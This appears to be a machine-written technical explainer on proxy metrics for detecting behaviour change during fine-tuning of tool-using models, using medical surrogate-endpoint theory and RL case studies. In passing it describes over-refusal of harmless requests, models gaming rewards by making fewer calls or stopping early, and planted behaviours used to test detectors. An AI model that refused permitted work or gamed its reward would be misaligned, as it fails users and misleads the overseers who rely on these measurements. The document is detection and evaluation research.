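# Proxy metrics for detecting behaviour change during fine-tuning of tool-using models

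## What is measured and what it might reveal

A tool-using language model can call other programs while it writes, for example to search the web, do a calculation or read a file, and then continue using the result. Developers often adapt such a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower range of material. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that nobody intended to change. A model that used to search before answering may stop searching, write answers half as long, or start declining requests that it used to carry out.

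A proxy metric is an easily logged quantity from which developers infer a behaviour that is harder to measure, called the target behaviour. The most important proxies for tool-using models are response time, output length, refusal rate and tool-call frequency. Target behaviours include calling a tool when the task needs one and refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones. If a model makes fewer tool calls after fine-tuning, developers cannot tell from the count alone whether it has become more efficient, started refusing harmless work, or stopped using tools it still needs.

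### One rollout

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a standard for logging what AI applications do, gives an example in which a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model responds with a call, which consists of the name of a tool, get_weather, and one argument, the location Paris. The application runs the tool and gets back "rainy, 57°F", and the model then reports this to the user in a sentence. Many models would also write some reasoning before the call, for instance that the current weather has to come from a live source. The sequence of request, reasoning, call, result and answer is one rollout, a complete attempt at a task.

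The model calls a tool by writing text in an agreed format, which the surrounding program must recognise as a call before running the tool. In *PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the model writes each call as a short structured record, with the function's name and its arguments, between an opening and a closing tag. In *VerlTool* (2025), a framework for training tool-using models, each tool has its own stop markers, and text that ends in one of them counts as a call to that tool.

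Hu and colleagues describe a rollout as a series of steps, each consisting of reasoning, a tool call and the tool's output, followed by final reasoning that leads to the answer. A rollout with no such steps is tool-free. Harder tasks involve repeating these steps before the final reasoning.

### How fine-tuning changes the habit of calling

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example responses, often whole rollouts, and train the model to imitate them one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word). Hu and colleagues computed the training error only on tokens that the model would have to write itself (reasoning, calls and answers) and masked the tool results, so the model was not trained to predict them. Training sets differ widely in how many tool calls their examples contain. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) describes three public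 sets. xLAM averages 1.69 calls per example and has no examples without a call. ToolACE averages 0.79, and Glaive averages 0.34, with 73.3% of its examples in a category labelled "no-call / refusal". A model that imitates Glaive would call tools much less than one that imitates xLAM, even if the developers never considered call frequency.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a reward, and training makes the better-scored attempts more likely. The model can thus learn when to call a tool from success or failure at the task, as *Mind the Tool Failures* (2026) describes, without a demonstration to copy. How training changes tool use depends heavily on the scoring rule. Laskar and colleagues score the call itself, with a weight of 0.2 on valid format, 0.3 on the right tool and 0.5 on the right arguments, and they also reward the model for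 making no call where none is needed. Hu and colleagues reward only a correct final answer, so any change in the number of calls is a by-product of training for correct answers. In *The post-training instrument cluster*, von Csefalvay (2025) notes that the reward is also a proxy for what the developers want, so a developer who watches call counts during RL is using one proxy to check training that is guided by another.

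A common form of RL for these models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores several attempts at the same task against one another. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for an open-source training program, the program samples a group of responses to each prompt, computes a reward for each, and turns the rewards into "advantages":

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

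If a model makes five attempts at one question and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of about +1.22, and each wrong one about −0.82. Training then raises the probability of the text in the two correct attempts and lowers it in the other three. If all five attempts are correct or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the comparison provides no training signal.

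Every token the model wrote in an attempt gets the same advantage, including the tokens of its tool calls. The training program normally masks out the tool results, as in SFT. If the two correct attempts happened to be the ones without a search, the update makes searching on that question less likely, even though searching may not have caused the three failures. Over many questions such accidents should partly cancel out, but the effect will not cancel out where tool-using attempts fail more often for some systematic reason.

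### Why developers count calls instead of judging them

A developer could, in principle, check whether a model uses its tools sensibly by reading the rollouts. In the training runs of Hu and colleagues, each of the 32 updates used 512 questions with five attempts at each, so a single run produced 81,920 rollouts, each with up to eight calls. To judge one call properly, a grader has to work out what information the model had just before it, whether a tool could have added anything, whether the arguments were right, and what the model did with the result. Hu and colleagues used a second language model to answer questions of this kind, and only on a sample.

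Rollouts elsewhere are far longer. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions research problems on which a model may call a search tool 600 times. The *Trace Function Usage Instructions* for verl, another training program, warn that tracing every sample in full can produce large amounts of data and significant costs, and verl provides a setting that keeps only a few random samples per training step. For applications already in use, OpenTelemetry advises against recording the text of prompts and answers by default, because it is bulky and often sensitive.

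Counts avoid nearly all of this. The program that runs the tools already handles every call, so counting them takes almost no extra computation. Developers also pay for tokens and calls, so a call count is a direct measure of spending. It becomes a proxy only when someone uses it as evidence about the model's decisions. Reading is still necessary, and von Csefalvay recommends looking at sample outputs at intervals throughout training because some failures leave every logged curve looking normal.

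### The four proxies

Response time is the number of seconds from the arrival of the user's request to the last token of the final answer, including any time spent waiting for tools. Developers usually average it over all rollouts on a fixed set of tasks. Standard logs do not always contain this number. OpenTelemetry defines the time to the first token, the time per token after that, and the duration of a whole request to the model, but the Paris rollout contains two such requests with a tool execution between them, so a developer has to time the entire span. The "step time" in Hugging Face's training logs is instead the duration of one training step for a whole batch of prompts.

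Output length is the number of tokens the model writes in a rollout, across its reasoning, tool calls and answer. It should exclude text that tools return, because otherwise opening one long web page would make the model's output look longer. Hugging Face excludes this text from its length statistics for tool-using models. It also logs two averages, one for all responses and one for those that finished normally. When the length limit cuts off many responses, the two averages diverge, and the overall average partly reflects the limit. As with response time, the average should cover every rollout on the same tasks, including refusals.

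The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines, so its meaning depends on what was requested. Developers want a high rate on harmful requests, but each refusal of a harmless request is an over-refusal, meaning that the model declined something it should have done. A single rate over a mixture of the two could stay the same while the model became laxer with harmful requests and stricter with harmless ones. The rate also depends on what counts as declining. The "no-call / refusal" label in the comparison by Laskar and colleagues groups refusals with responses that make no tool call, although a model can answer a question well without using a tool. A refusal rate should count only requests that the model turned down.

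Tool-call frequency, or calls per task, is the total number of calls divided by the number of rollouts, including the rollouts that contain no call. It has two factors:

calls per task = tool-initiation rate × call depth

The tool-initiation rate is the share of rollouts with at least one call, and call depth is the mean number of calls among those rollouts. With one rollout per task, their product is the mean number of calls per task. Suppose that a model makes 180 calls over 100 tasks and that 60 of the rollouts contain a call. The initiation rate is 0.6, the depth is 3 and the product is 1.8. If calls per task later fall to 0.9 and the log records only that figure, we can't tell whether the model is using tools on half as many tasks, with three calls each as before (0.3 × 3), or on just as many tasks with half the calls (0.6 × 1.5). The first pattern suggests a change in whether the model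 uses tools at all, and the second a change in how long it continues once it has started.

The two factors together still leave out which tools the model used. Ten calls to one tool and one call to each of ten tools give the same frequency. *MLToolBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that do machine-learning work, therefore reports three figures: how many of five rollouts use a given category of tool at least once, the number of calls per rollout, and the number of different tools called.

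The measurements also depend on what counts as a call. An attempted call fails if the program cannot parse what the model wrote, or if the program runs the call and it ends in an error, such as a timeout. It succeeds if it returns a result. Hu and colleagues count a call once the program has tried to execute a supported tool, so their figures exclude malformed records and unknown tool names but include calls that run and fail. OpenTelemetry's standard gives each tool execution its own log entry, with an error type if it failed. A call can succeed in this sense without being useful, for example when a search returns five irrelevant pages.

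### Five explanations for a fall in calls

The favourable explanation for a drop in calls per task after fine-tuning is that the model has become more efficient, meaning it gets the same or better results on the same tasks with fewer calls, fewer tokens or less time. For example, a model that used to run three nearly identical searches to find the year a bridge opened now searches once and gives the same correct year. Yang and colleagues likewise call a system efficient only if its task quality is acceptable. In their view, a model uses tools efficiently if it makes a call only when the expected reduction in uncertainty or error justifies the resources it uses. On some tasks, that could mean more calls than before.

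Over-refusal also lowers the tool-call count. For example, a user asks a coding assistant to kill a frozen process on their own laptop, and the fine-tuned model declines, perhaps because the wording resembles requests it learned to refuse. The log then shows zero calls for the task. Developers test for over-refusal with harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones.

Suppressed tool use occurs when the model doesn't make calls that would have improved the result, though it still can. For example, a model asked about the weather in Paris might answer "mild and cloudy", a reasonable guess for the season, without calling a tool, yet write a correct call when told to use get_weather. *One Tool Is Enough* (2025), which trains models to navigate software repositories, suggests one possible cause. If the reward includes the share of calls that succeed, a model can improve its score by making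 fewer calls to avoid the risk of failure. The study therefore tracks the total number of tool-calling turns alongside the number of successful ones.

A fourth possibility is that the model makes malformed calls. After fine-tuning on examples in a slightly different format, it might leave off a closing bracket, or call weather_lookup when the only available tool is get_weather. The program then executes nothing, so tool use drops under Hu and colleagues' counting rule, even though the model attempts calls as often as before.

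Finally, the tasks or tools may have changed while the model's habits stayed the same. If a search service starts to return whole articles instead of two-line extracts, one call can replace three. A later batch of training questions may contain more mental arithmetic and fewer questions about current events. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) lists several smaller changes to the set-up that can also shift measurements of tool calling and often go undocumented: the random seed, the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), the template that turns a conversation into model input, and how earlier reasoning carries over between turns.

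A drop in tool calls can have several causes at once. Suppose that a model made 180 calls over 100 tasks before fine-tuning and 120 after. Of the missing 60, perhaps 30 were duplicate searches, 20 were for harmless requests that the model now declines, and 10 are still written but no longer parse. The developers wanted only the first 30 to disappear, which is half of the logged reduction.

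## When a proxy can stand in for the behaviour

Someone has to show that the number of tool calls tracks the behaviour it is meant to measure before a developer can treat a fall in calls as a gain in efficiency. Medical statisticians have worked on the same problem for decades. A trial of a heart drug may take many years to show a difference in deaths, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure. They call this earlier measurement a surrogate endpoint and the outcome that matters the true endpoint.

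Surrogates have a mixed record in medicine. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, recall that the US drug regulator approved the diabetes drug Jardiance for its effect on blood glucose, and that results two years later showed a lower risk of cardiovascular death. The regulator also approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because it reduced plaque in the brain, but patients turned out to be no better off and the manufacturer withdrew it. According to the National Academies, the drugs in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial suppressed irregular heartbeats as intended, but mortality rose.

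### Prentice's criteria

*Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) set a strict standard. A variable counts as a surrogate only if a test for any effect of the treatment on that variable is also a valid test for an effect on the true endpoint. Statisticians usually split this standard into separate conditions, and *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, 2023) lists several of them as tests.

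For fine-tuning, the training takes the place of the treatment. The training must change the proxy, and the proxy must be associated with the target behaviour. The most demanding condition is that, once we know the proxy's value, knowing which training the model received does not help us predict the behaviour any better.

P(behaviour | proxy, training) = P(behaviour | proxy)

Prentice describes this as a requirement that the surrogate "capture" the treatment's effect, so we can call it the "capture condition". Molenberghs also lists the condition that the treatment must affect the true endpoint, so developers can't validate a proxy on runs in which the target behaviour never changed.

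Tool-call counts fail the capture condition. Suppose a test set has 100 tasks, 40 of which need no tool. The original model makes no call on 40 tasks, and 36 of those need no tool, so skipping the tool was sensible in 90% of its call-free rollouts. After fine-tuning, the model makes no call on 70 tasks, of which 39 need no tool, so the share drops to 56%. The call count is zero in both sets of rollouts, but knowing whether a rollout came before or after fine-tuning still changes our estimate of whether skipping the tool was sensible.

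Averages over whole models have the same defect, since an efficient model and an over-refusing one can make equally few calls per task. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in tests where a model estimates a physical quantity from pixels. If graders score only the number, they can't distinguish a model that reads the scale from one that makes a plausible guess. They can tell the two apart by changing the scale, because a real measurement has to change by a known factor while a guess stays the same. A model could still use the scale but ignore the frame rate, and detecting that requires another change to the input. A call count with five possible causes will likewise need more than one follow-up test.

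Prentice also suggests improving a crude surrogate by combining several measurements. For example, when complete disappearance of a tumour is too crude a surrogate for survival, he proposes adding categories for partial response. A developer could similarly log the tool-initiation rate, call depth, malformed calls and refusals together. These logs would reveal a formatting fault or a rise in refusals, but they might not distinguish efficient tool use from suppressed tool use, since both produce fewer valid calls and no refusals. The developer would need to check the quality of the answers to tell them apart.

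A proxy's validity also depends on the treatments being compared. In Prentice's example, blood pressure may be a fair surrogate for heart disease in trials of blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in trials of cholesterol drugs. Similarly, if a developer validates a call count on SFT runs whose training examples had duplicate searches removed, the result doesn't carry over to an RL run with a new scoring rule.

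### The surrogate paradox

A proxy can mislead about the direction of a change as well as its size. In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the proxy, and better proxy values are associated with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes outcomes worse.

For example, developers might test a model on 50 easy and 50 hard tasks and count fewer tool calls as an improvement. Before fine-tuning, the model makes one call on each easy task and five on each hard one. Afterwards, it handles the easy tasks as before, but it stops after one call on 30 of the hard tasks and gets only six of those 30 right.

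| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with one call | 50, of which 45 correct (90%) | 80, of which 51 correct (64%) |
| Rollouts with five calls | 50, of which 30 correct (60%) | 20, of which 12 correct (60%) |
| Calls per task | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Correct answers | 75 | 63 |

In both columns, rollouts with fewer calls are right more often because they include the easy tasks. Training cut calls by 40%, but accuracy fell by 12 points. A developer who knew only that calls had dropped and that rollouts with fewer calls are right more often might have expected accuracy to rise.

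*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Better surrogate values must go with better outcomes, the treatment must shift the whole distribution of the surrogate in the good direction, and at any given value of the surrogate, treated patients must do at least as well as untreated ones. The example violates only the third condition, since accuracy on one-call rollouts drops from 90% to 64%. The third condition is weaker than the capture condition, which would require the two rates to be equal. It is enough for a developer who only wants to know whether fewer calls did harm, but someone still has to grade the answers to check it.

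Developers won't want to grade every run. Hsiao and colleagues study the equivalent problem in medicine, where researchers measured both the surrogate and the true endpoint in an earlier Study A but only the surrogate in a new Study B. Even if every condition held in Study A, the relation between the two measurements may have changed since. Hsiao and colleagues therefore generate many relations close to the one in Study A and examine how often the treatment's effect would be harmful.

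A rough version works for the table. Given the old accuracies of 90% and 60% and the new counts, a developer would predict 84 correct answers, nine more than before. But if accuracy on one-call rollouts fell below about 79%, the model would get fewer answers right than before. A drop of that size would be modest for a model that may have learned to give up early, so the prediction is not very reliable.

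### Goodhart's law

Even a proxy that has tracked a behaviour well can fail once training targets it directly. Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart's original argument, made in 1975 about monetary policy, was that a statistical regularity tends to break down when authorities use it for control.

GRPO's advantage formula shows the mechanism in language models. Suppose that a model makes five attempts at a question, all wrong, with 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 tokens. If the reward depends only on correctness, every advantage is zero, and developers who monitor output length have not influenced it. If they add a penalty of 0.1 for every 200 tokens, the rewards run from −0.1 to −0.5, and the shortest wrong answer gets an advantage of about +1.41. The update then favours stopping early on questions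 that the model can't yet solve. Length previously fell only when shorter attempts happened to be better, but under the penalty it can fall for any reason, so a short answer is weaker evidence of concise reasoning. Both this penalty and a reward for fewer tool calls are instances of Goodhart's law.

Developers who monitor a metric without training on it avoid most of the optimization pressure, but they reintroduce some if they use the metric to make decisions. For example, if they save twenty checkpoints and release the one with the fewest tool calls, they are selecting on the number of calls, though far less intensively than an RL run that rewarded fewer calls would.

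Acting on a surrogate can also break its link to the outcome, even when nobody is trying to improve the surrogate. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, give the example of doctors who prescribe more aggressive treatment after breast surgery to patients whose tumours responded poorly to the first drugs. If the extra treatment prolongs life, patients given a drug with a low response rate may survive as long as those given one with a high rate. Similarly, if a developer notices a drop in tool calls halfway through a run and adds more tool-use examples to the data, the drop no longer predicts how the finished model behaves, even if it was a good warning at the time.

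### Correlation across runs and checkpoints

One way to validate a proxy is to check whether it correlates with the target behaviour. The result can depend heavily on the units being compared. Buyse and colleagues distinguish correlation across individual patients from correlation across whole trials, and the two can disagree completely.

In operable breast cancer, patients with a complete response, meaning that doctors found no remaining tumour after the initial drug treatment, had relapses and other adverse events at 0.44 times the rate of other patients. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a drug's effect on complete responses explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on such events (R² = 0.03). One reason is that low-risk patients tend to do well on both measures whatever drug they take. Disease-free survival, by contrast, tracked overall survival closely in early HER2-positive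 breast cancer, both among patients (correlation 0.90) and across eight trials (R² = 0.85).

In the analogy with clinical trials, a rollout corresponds to a patient and a fine-tuning run to a trial. Within one model, rollouts with fewer tool calls may be right more often because easy tasks need fewer calls. To find out whether a change in the number of calls predicts a change in behaviour, a developer needs many runs with different data, rewards and random seeds. For each run, the developer measures how much calls per task and a graded measure of tool decisions have changed from the starting model, then correlates the two changes across runs. Intermediate checkpoints provide more data points without more training, but checkpoints from one run share their training data and seed, so twenty of them provide much less evidence than twenty runs.

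With a dozen runs, the estimated R² will be imprecise. The 95% confidence interval was 0 to 0.25 for that R² of 0.03, and 0.67 to 1.00 for the R² of 0.85. A strong correlation can also weaken over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, Buyse and colleagues report an R² of 0.98 between effects on disease progression and effects on survival, based on ten trials from a period when there were few follow-up treatments. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46.

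### Planting a known change

Developers can test a proxy by deliberately training a model to behave differently and checking whether the proxy detects the change. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a similar method from software engineering called mutation testing, in which engineers insert small faults into a program and count how many the tests catch. The corresponding measures for a proxy are its detection rate (the share of altered models it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of unaltered models it flags).

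The planted change has to be real and appear only where the developers intended. *How to train your model organism* (2026), a guide to building models with a planted behaviour, recommends measuring the behaviour on prompts that should trigger it and on matching prompts without the trigger. If developers trained a model to skip searches about current events, they would also check that it still searches for, say, the text of an old law.

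Few studies from 2025 and 2026 validate a behavioural proxy in this way, and the closest ones planted changes in toxicity, writing style or personality rather than tool use. Richter, He and colleagues used toxicity in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024), which appeared at a 2025 conference. They fine-tuned three small open models to remove their safety training and saved ten checkpoints of each. Software then scored the toxicity of each model's responses, and a statistical test compared the scores with those of the original. The test's false-alarm guarantee holds however often someone checks the results. For Llama 3, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time. When Richter and colleagues compared each original model with itself under different random seeds, fewer than 5% of the tests raised an alarm.

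That false-alarm check is easy to pass, because two samples from one model differ only by chance, whereas any fine-tuning changes something. Richter and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, and at strict settings the test flagged all five models. They had therefore included a tolerance, which lets the developer set how large a shift to ignore. Surprisingly, the model that shifted most was one trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, which became more toxic than a model tuned to refuse less.

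Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) use a better comparison group in *Behavioral Canaries*. To detect whether a provider had trained on its users' documents, they planted a preference for a stylistic quirk, such as a short run of emoji, in responses to documents that contained a rare marker. They trained 100 models with RL on each of two datasets, half with these documents and half without, and measured how much the marker raised the probability of the quirk. At a threshold that flagged at most 10% of the models trained without the documents, they detected 67% of the models trained with them on a question-answering dataset and 60% on meeting summaries. The false-alarm rate comes from 50 separately trained models, so it reflects ordinary variation between runs. The samples are still small, and the interval around the 67% extends from 33% to 77%.

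Chen and colleagues calculate that 87% of the flags on the question-answering dataset would be correct, but this assumes that half of all models are affected. If only one in ten were affected, 43% of the flags would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates. The one-in-ten case is closer to that of a developer who checks every routine fine-tuning run for a rare fault.

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, tested Anthropic's automated tool for measuring behaviour by using system prompts, instead of fine-tuning, to produce ten quirks. The tool distinguished the altered model from the unaltered one on nine of them. The exception was self-promotion, because the unaltered model promoted itself about as often in the transcripts as the altered one.

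Bhardwaj's own experiments, on shopping, customer-support and coding agents, are the closest to tool use. They compare a pass/fail test with a "fingerprint" of each rollout, built from features such as tool usage, token counts and step structure. The pass rate stayed at 100%, so the pass/fail test detected nothing, while the fingerprint had a reported detection power of 86%. Since no agent got worse at its task, this is evidence that the fingerprint detects differences in how agents work, but not that it detects harm.

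Sensitivity alone is easy for a proxy to achieve. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) detects a single step of fine-tuning from the probabilities a model assigns to its output tokens, but the method does not show which behaviour has changed.

To test a call count properly, developers would need several groups of fine-tuned models. They might train 20 to withhold useful calls, 20 only to drop duplicate searches, and 20 on unrelated material. A rule that flags any fall in calls of more than 30% might catch 18 models in the first group, but also flag 17 in the second and one in the third. Its false-alarm rate for suppressed tool use would be 85% measured on the second group and 5% measured on the third.

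Anyone who claims that a proxy works has to name the behaviour it detects and the alternatives it can rule out. *Exposure is not manifestation* (2026) reports a case where one detection score covered two distinct targets, and separating them reversed the ranking of the detection methods.

### Predicting later results

A proxy can also be useful if it predicts something that developers measure only later. *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, AAAI-26) tried this for tool use, an ability that models barely show during pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. The aim was to use other test scores to predict which of several pretraining set-ups would produce the best tool user after fine-tuning.

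Zhang and colleagues started with 42 benchmarks in areas such as reasoning, language and general knowledge, and rated them on two properties. One was alignment, the correlation between a benchmark's scores and tool-use scores across 34 existing models. Reasoning and problem-solving tasks ranked highest.

Consistency is the variance of a benchmark's scores across five small models with different training data, divided by the variance across three models that differ only in how the same data source was randomly shuffled. C3, a reading-comprehension test, had variances of 51.97 and 0.91, a ratio of about 57, so its scores depend far more on the data than on chance. OCNLI, a test of logical inference, had a ratio of 0.88, so chance moved its scores at least as much as the data did.

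Benchmarks that passed a minimum on both properties received a weight:

weight = alignment × f(consistency) / sum of the same product over all selected benchmarks

The function f maps the ratio to between 0 and 1, so one extreme value can't dominate. The forecast for a set-up is the weighted sum of its benchmark scores at a checkpoint.

The test covered six pretraining set-ups (three data-filtering methods, each with two learning-rate schedules) at two model sizes, 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. After pretraining on 3.6 trillion tokens, all the models were given the same fine-tuning on tool calls and tested on two tool-use benchmarks, T-Eval and CIBench. The six set-ups form 15 pairs, and the table shows how many pairs each forecasting method put in the wrong order. Random guessing would misorder 7.5 on average.

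| Forecast from | 1.8B, T-Eval | 1.8B, CIBench | 7B, T-Eval | 7B, CIBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted benchmarks | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Same, without consistency | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Same, without alignment | 5 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Plain average of benchmarks | 6 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Error in predicting text (perplexity) | 6 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Scaling-law extrapolation | 10 | 8 | 10 | 11 |

The weighting clearly helps, but the forecasts are good only late in pretraining. The top row comes from the end of pretraining. At 0.5 trillion tokens, about a seventh of the way through, the method misordered five pairs for the smaller model and three for the larger. This is partly because the two learning-rate schedules gave identical scores until late in training, so no early measurement could distinguish them. The differences to be predicted were also small, with the six 1.8B models scoring between 21.90 and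 23.86 on T-Eval.

The consistency ratio would be useful for call counts too. A developer could fine-tune one model on several datasets, repeat one of those runs with several seeds, and divide the variance in calls per task between datasets by the variance between seeds. If the ratio is near 1, a drop in calls after switching datasets may be only noise.

The forecast concerns capability and does not detect a change in conduct. A model could keep its score on a tool-use benchmark through fine-tuning and still stop searching when a user leaves the choice to it. To validate a proxy for conduct by prediction, developers would have to commit to a forecast about conduct and then record how often it comes true. For example, they could predict that runs whose tool-initiation rate halves in the first 100 steps will end up answering fewer search-dependent questions correctly.

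## Tool calls in training logs

During reinforcement learning, developers usually plot the average number of tool calls at each training step next to the reward. The plot is easiest to interpret when the reward depends only on the final answer, because making a call then doesn't directly change the reward. In published runs of this kind, the average rises in some and falls in others.

### Runs in which calls fell

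*OPENTHINKIMG* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, to answer questions about charts. The model could call tools that read text in the image, zoom in on part of it, mark a point or draw a line across to an axis. Su and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 1,471 rollouts with tool calls and an equal number of text-only reasoning examples. They then ran 500 steps of RL with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Tool calls per task started at about 0.63 and settled between 0.10 and 0.12 after 250 to 300 steps.

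Su and colleagues interpret the fall as learned efficiency, with the model coming to use tools mainly where they clearly helped. Accuracy rose from 45.67% after SFT to 59.39% after RL, while a comparison model trained with RL but without the tools' visual output reached only 51.63%. However, a model that averages 0.12 calls per task uses a tool on at most 12% of tasks. If it behaved on the test as it did at the end of training, tool results could account for the whole 7.76-point gap between the two RL models only if they turned about two-thirds of the rollouts with a call from wrong to right. A very selective model might manage that. The visual feedback may instead have helped mainly during training, in which case the final model might answer about as well without tools. Su and colleagues report no tool-free test of the final model, so their results fit both explanations.

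Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, studied the same problem in more depth using Mini-o3, a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained to zoom in on parts of an image. They trained it further with RL on 1,200 questions about spatial layout, such as which of two objects is higher up or which way a person is facing. The tool-initiation rate fell from about 20% to about 2% within 80 steps, while accuracy on a benchmark of 5,250 multiple-choice questions rose from 54.5% to 59.2%. Kim and colleagues call this tool-use collapse. They saw it again on a dataset of 6,000 questions, where the initiation rate fell from about 40% to near zero.

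Length bias may explain why tool calls fall during training. Rollouts with tool calls take more turns, so they run out of turns more often, and a training program that counts these as failures will discourage calling. Kim and colleagues therefore excluded rollouts that ran out of turns from the comparison and used a version of the training objective meant to remove GRPO's preference for short responses. Tool calls still fell, so they conclude that length bias can't be the whole explanation, though they don't claim to have found the mechanism.

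Tool calls can also fall much faster. In *ParaVT* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about videos, calls per rollout fell from 2.5 to zero by the seventh step.

### Tools as temporary support

Kim and colleagues repeated their run with several changes. In one version, they banned the zoom tool throughout training and testing. In another, they gave a bonus reward to any rollout that contained a tool call and ended in a correct answer. They also tried adding an entropy term, which rewards the model for varying its choice of words when its attempts start becoming too similar.

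| Training run | Tool-initiation rate, start to end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 20% to 2% | 59.2% |
| Tools banned | 0% | 58.1% |
| Bonus for tool use | 20% to 100% | 59.9% |
| Entropy term | 20% to 3% | 62.9% |
| Entropy term, tools banned | 0% | 57.8% |

The final call rate predicts accuracy poorly here. Accuracy differed by 0.7 points between the runs that ended at 2% and 100%, but by 3.7 points between those that ended at 2% and 3%.

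The bonus produced more calls but not much more information. Kim and colleagues compared the image regions that the models zoomed in on at step 40, when the bonus-trained model zoomed roughly three times as often per question as the model trained on answers alone. The average overlap between zooms on the same question was nearly identical for the two models (0.557 and 0.554), so the additional calls mostly went to the same places. On a separate test of depth perception, the bonus-trained model scored 74.5%, below the original Mini-o3's 77.6%.

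Kim and colleagues explain the whole pattern by comparing tools to scaffolding. Early in training, zooming exposes the model to a wider range of visual evidence and lines of reasoning. The model learns from these to answer well from the full image, and then no longer needs the tool. If they are right, the fall to 2% makes the finished model more efficient, but removing the tool at the start to save money would have produced a worse model.

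The paper's first piece of evidence is that the run that stopped using its tools scored 1.1 points higher than the run that never had any. Each model answered all 5,250 questions eight times, so random variation in the sampled answers contributes a standard error of at most about 0.34 points to the difference, less than a third of the gap.

But Kim and colleagues report only one run per condition, and repeating the same recipe with a different random seed might easily move the result by a point. Grading adds some uncertainty too, because a second model identified the option each response had chosen, and human checkers disagreed with it in 4.4% of 384 cases. The disagreement rate was 2.3% for the run with only the answer reward and 6.25% for the run with the bonus, and the check did not include the banned runs. The ban also applied during testing, while the other model could still zoom. If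 it did so on 2% of the test, those calls could explain the gap only if more than half of them turned a wrong answer into a right one, which seems unlikely but possible.

The 1.1-point difference is therefore weak evidence on its own. The two runs with the entropy term are more persuasive, since the one with tools finished 5.1 points ahead of the one without. Kim and colleagues also tried applying the entropy term for only the first 60 steps and still reached 62.5%, which fits the idea that early exploration produces most of the gain. They also trained a model with the OpenThinkIMG tools on questions about medical images. The methods ranked in the same order, with 46.34% for the answer reward alone, 47.23% with the bonus and 48.78% with the entropy term, but the differences are small and they did not include a run with tools banned.

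### Runs in which calls rose

The number of tool calls doesn't always fall when only the final answer is rewarded. In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) gave a model a calculator for Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. They fine-tuned the model on examples in which a calculator call either corrected an arithmetic slip or confirmed a finished solution, then trained it with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others. Executable calls rose from below one per rollout to about one, and the share of new puzzles solved at the first attempt rose from 35.8% to 56.6%.

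A calculator suits this task because arithmetic slips were a common cause of failure, but the rise in calls does not show that the calculator became more useful. Xu and Wang also trained a model without it, which improved from 26.4% to 50.6%. The calculator model's lead shrank from 9.4 points before RL to 6.0 points after it, while its calls increased. Rising counts call for caution in general, because an answer-only reward does not penalise a needless call as long as the answer is right (*Spurious Tool Use*, 2026). Training can then make a pointless final check more likely, along with the reasoning that solved the puzzle.

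Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, got a larger rise in tool calls by splitting RL into two stages. The first stage rewards only correct use of the tools, such as zooming in on the region that contains the relevant object or turning a rotated page upright. The second rewards correct answers in the right format and gives no reward for tool calls. In the second stage, the model made around three to five calls per task, while a model rewarded for answers from the start stayed near one.

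Whether the extra calls helped depended on the task. On documents that Dong and colleagues had rotated or flipped, the two-stage model scored 77.3 and the answer-only model 62.6. On questions about tables, the two-stage model scored 70.2 and the answer-only model 70.6. Dong and colleagues also varied details of the first stage, and results improved with both more calls and fewer. When they reduced the penalty for zooming in on too large an area, calls rose from 2.13 to 3.20 per task and accuracy on a visual search test rose from 42.9% to 46.3%. When they removed upright pages from the first stage, calls on the rotated documents fell from 6.98 to 4.26 and the score rose from 67.1 to 79.4.

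A rise in tool calls can also come from a reward that isn't neutral about the number of calls. *PyVision-RL* (2026) attributes its growing call count to negative advantages for correct attempts that made relatively few calls. If the reward were 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a correct attempt could never score below its group's average, so the reward must have depended on something besides correctness.

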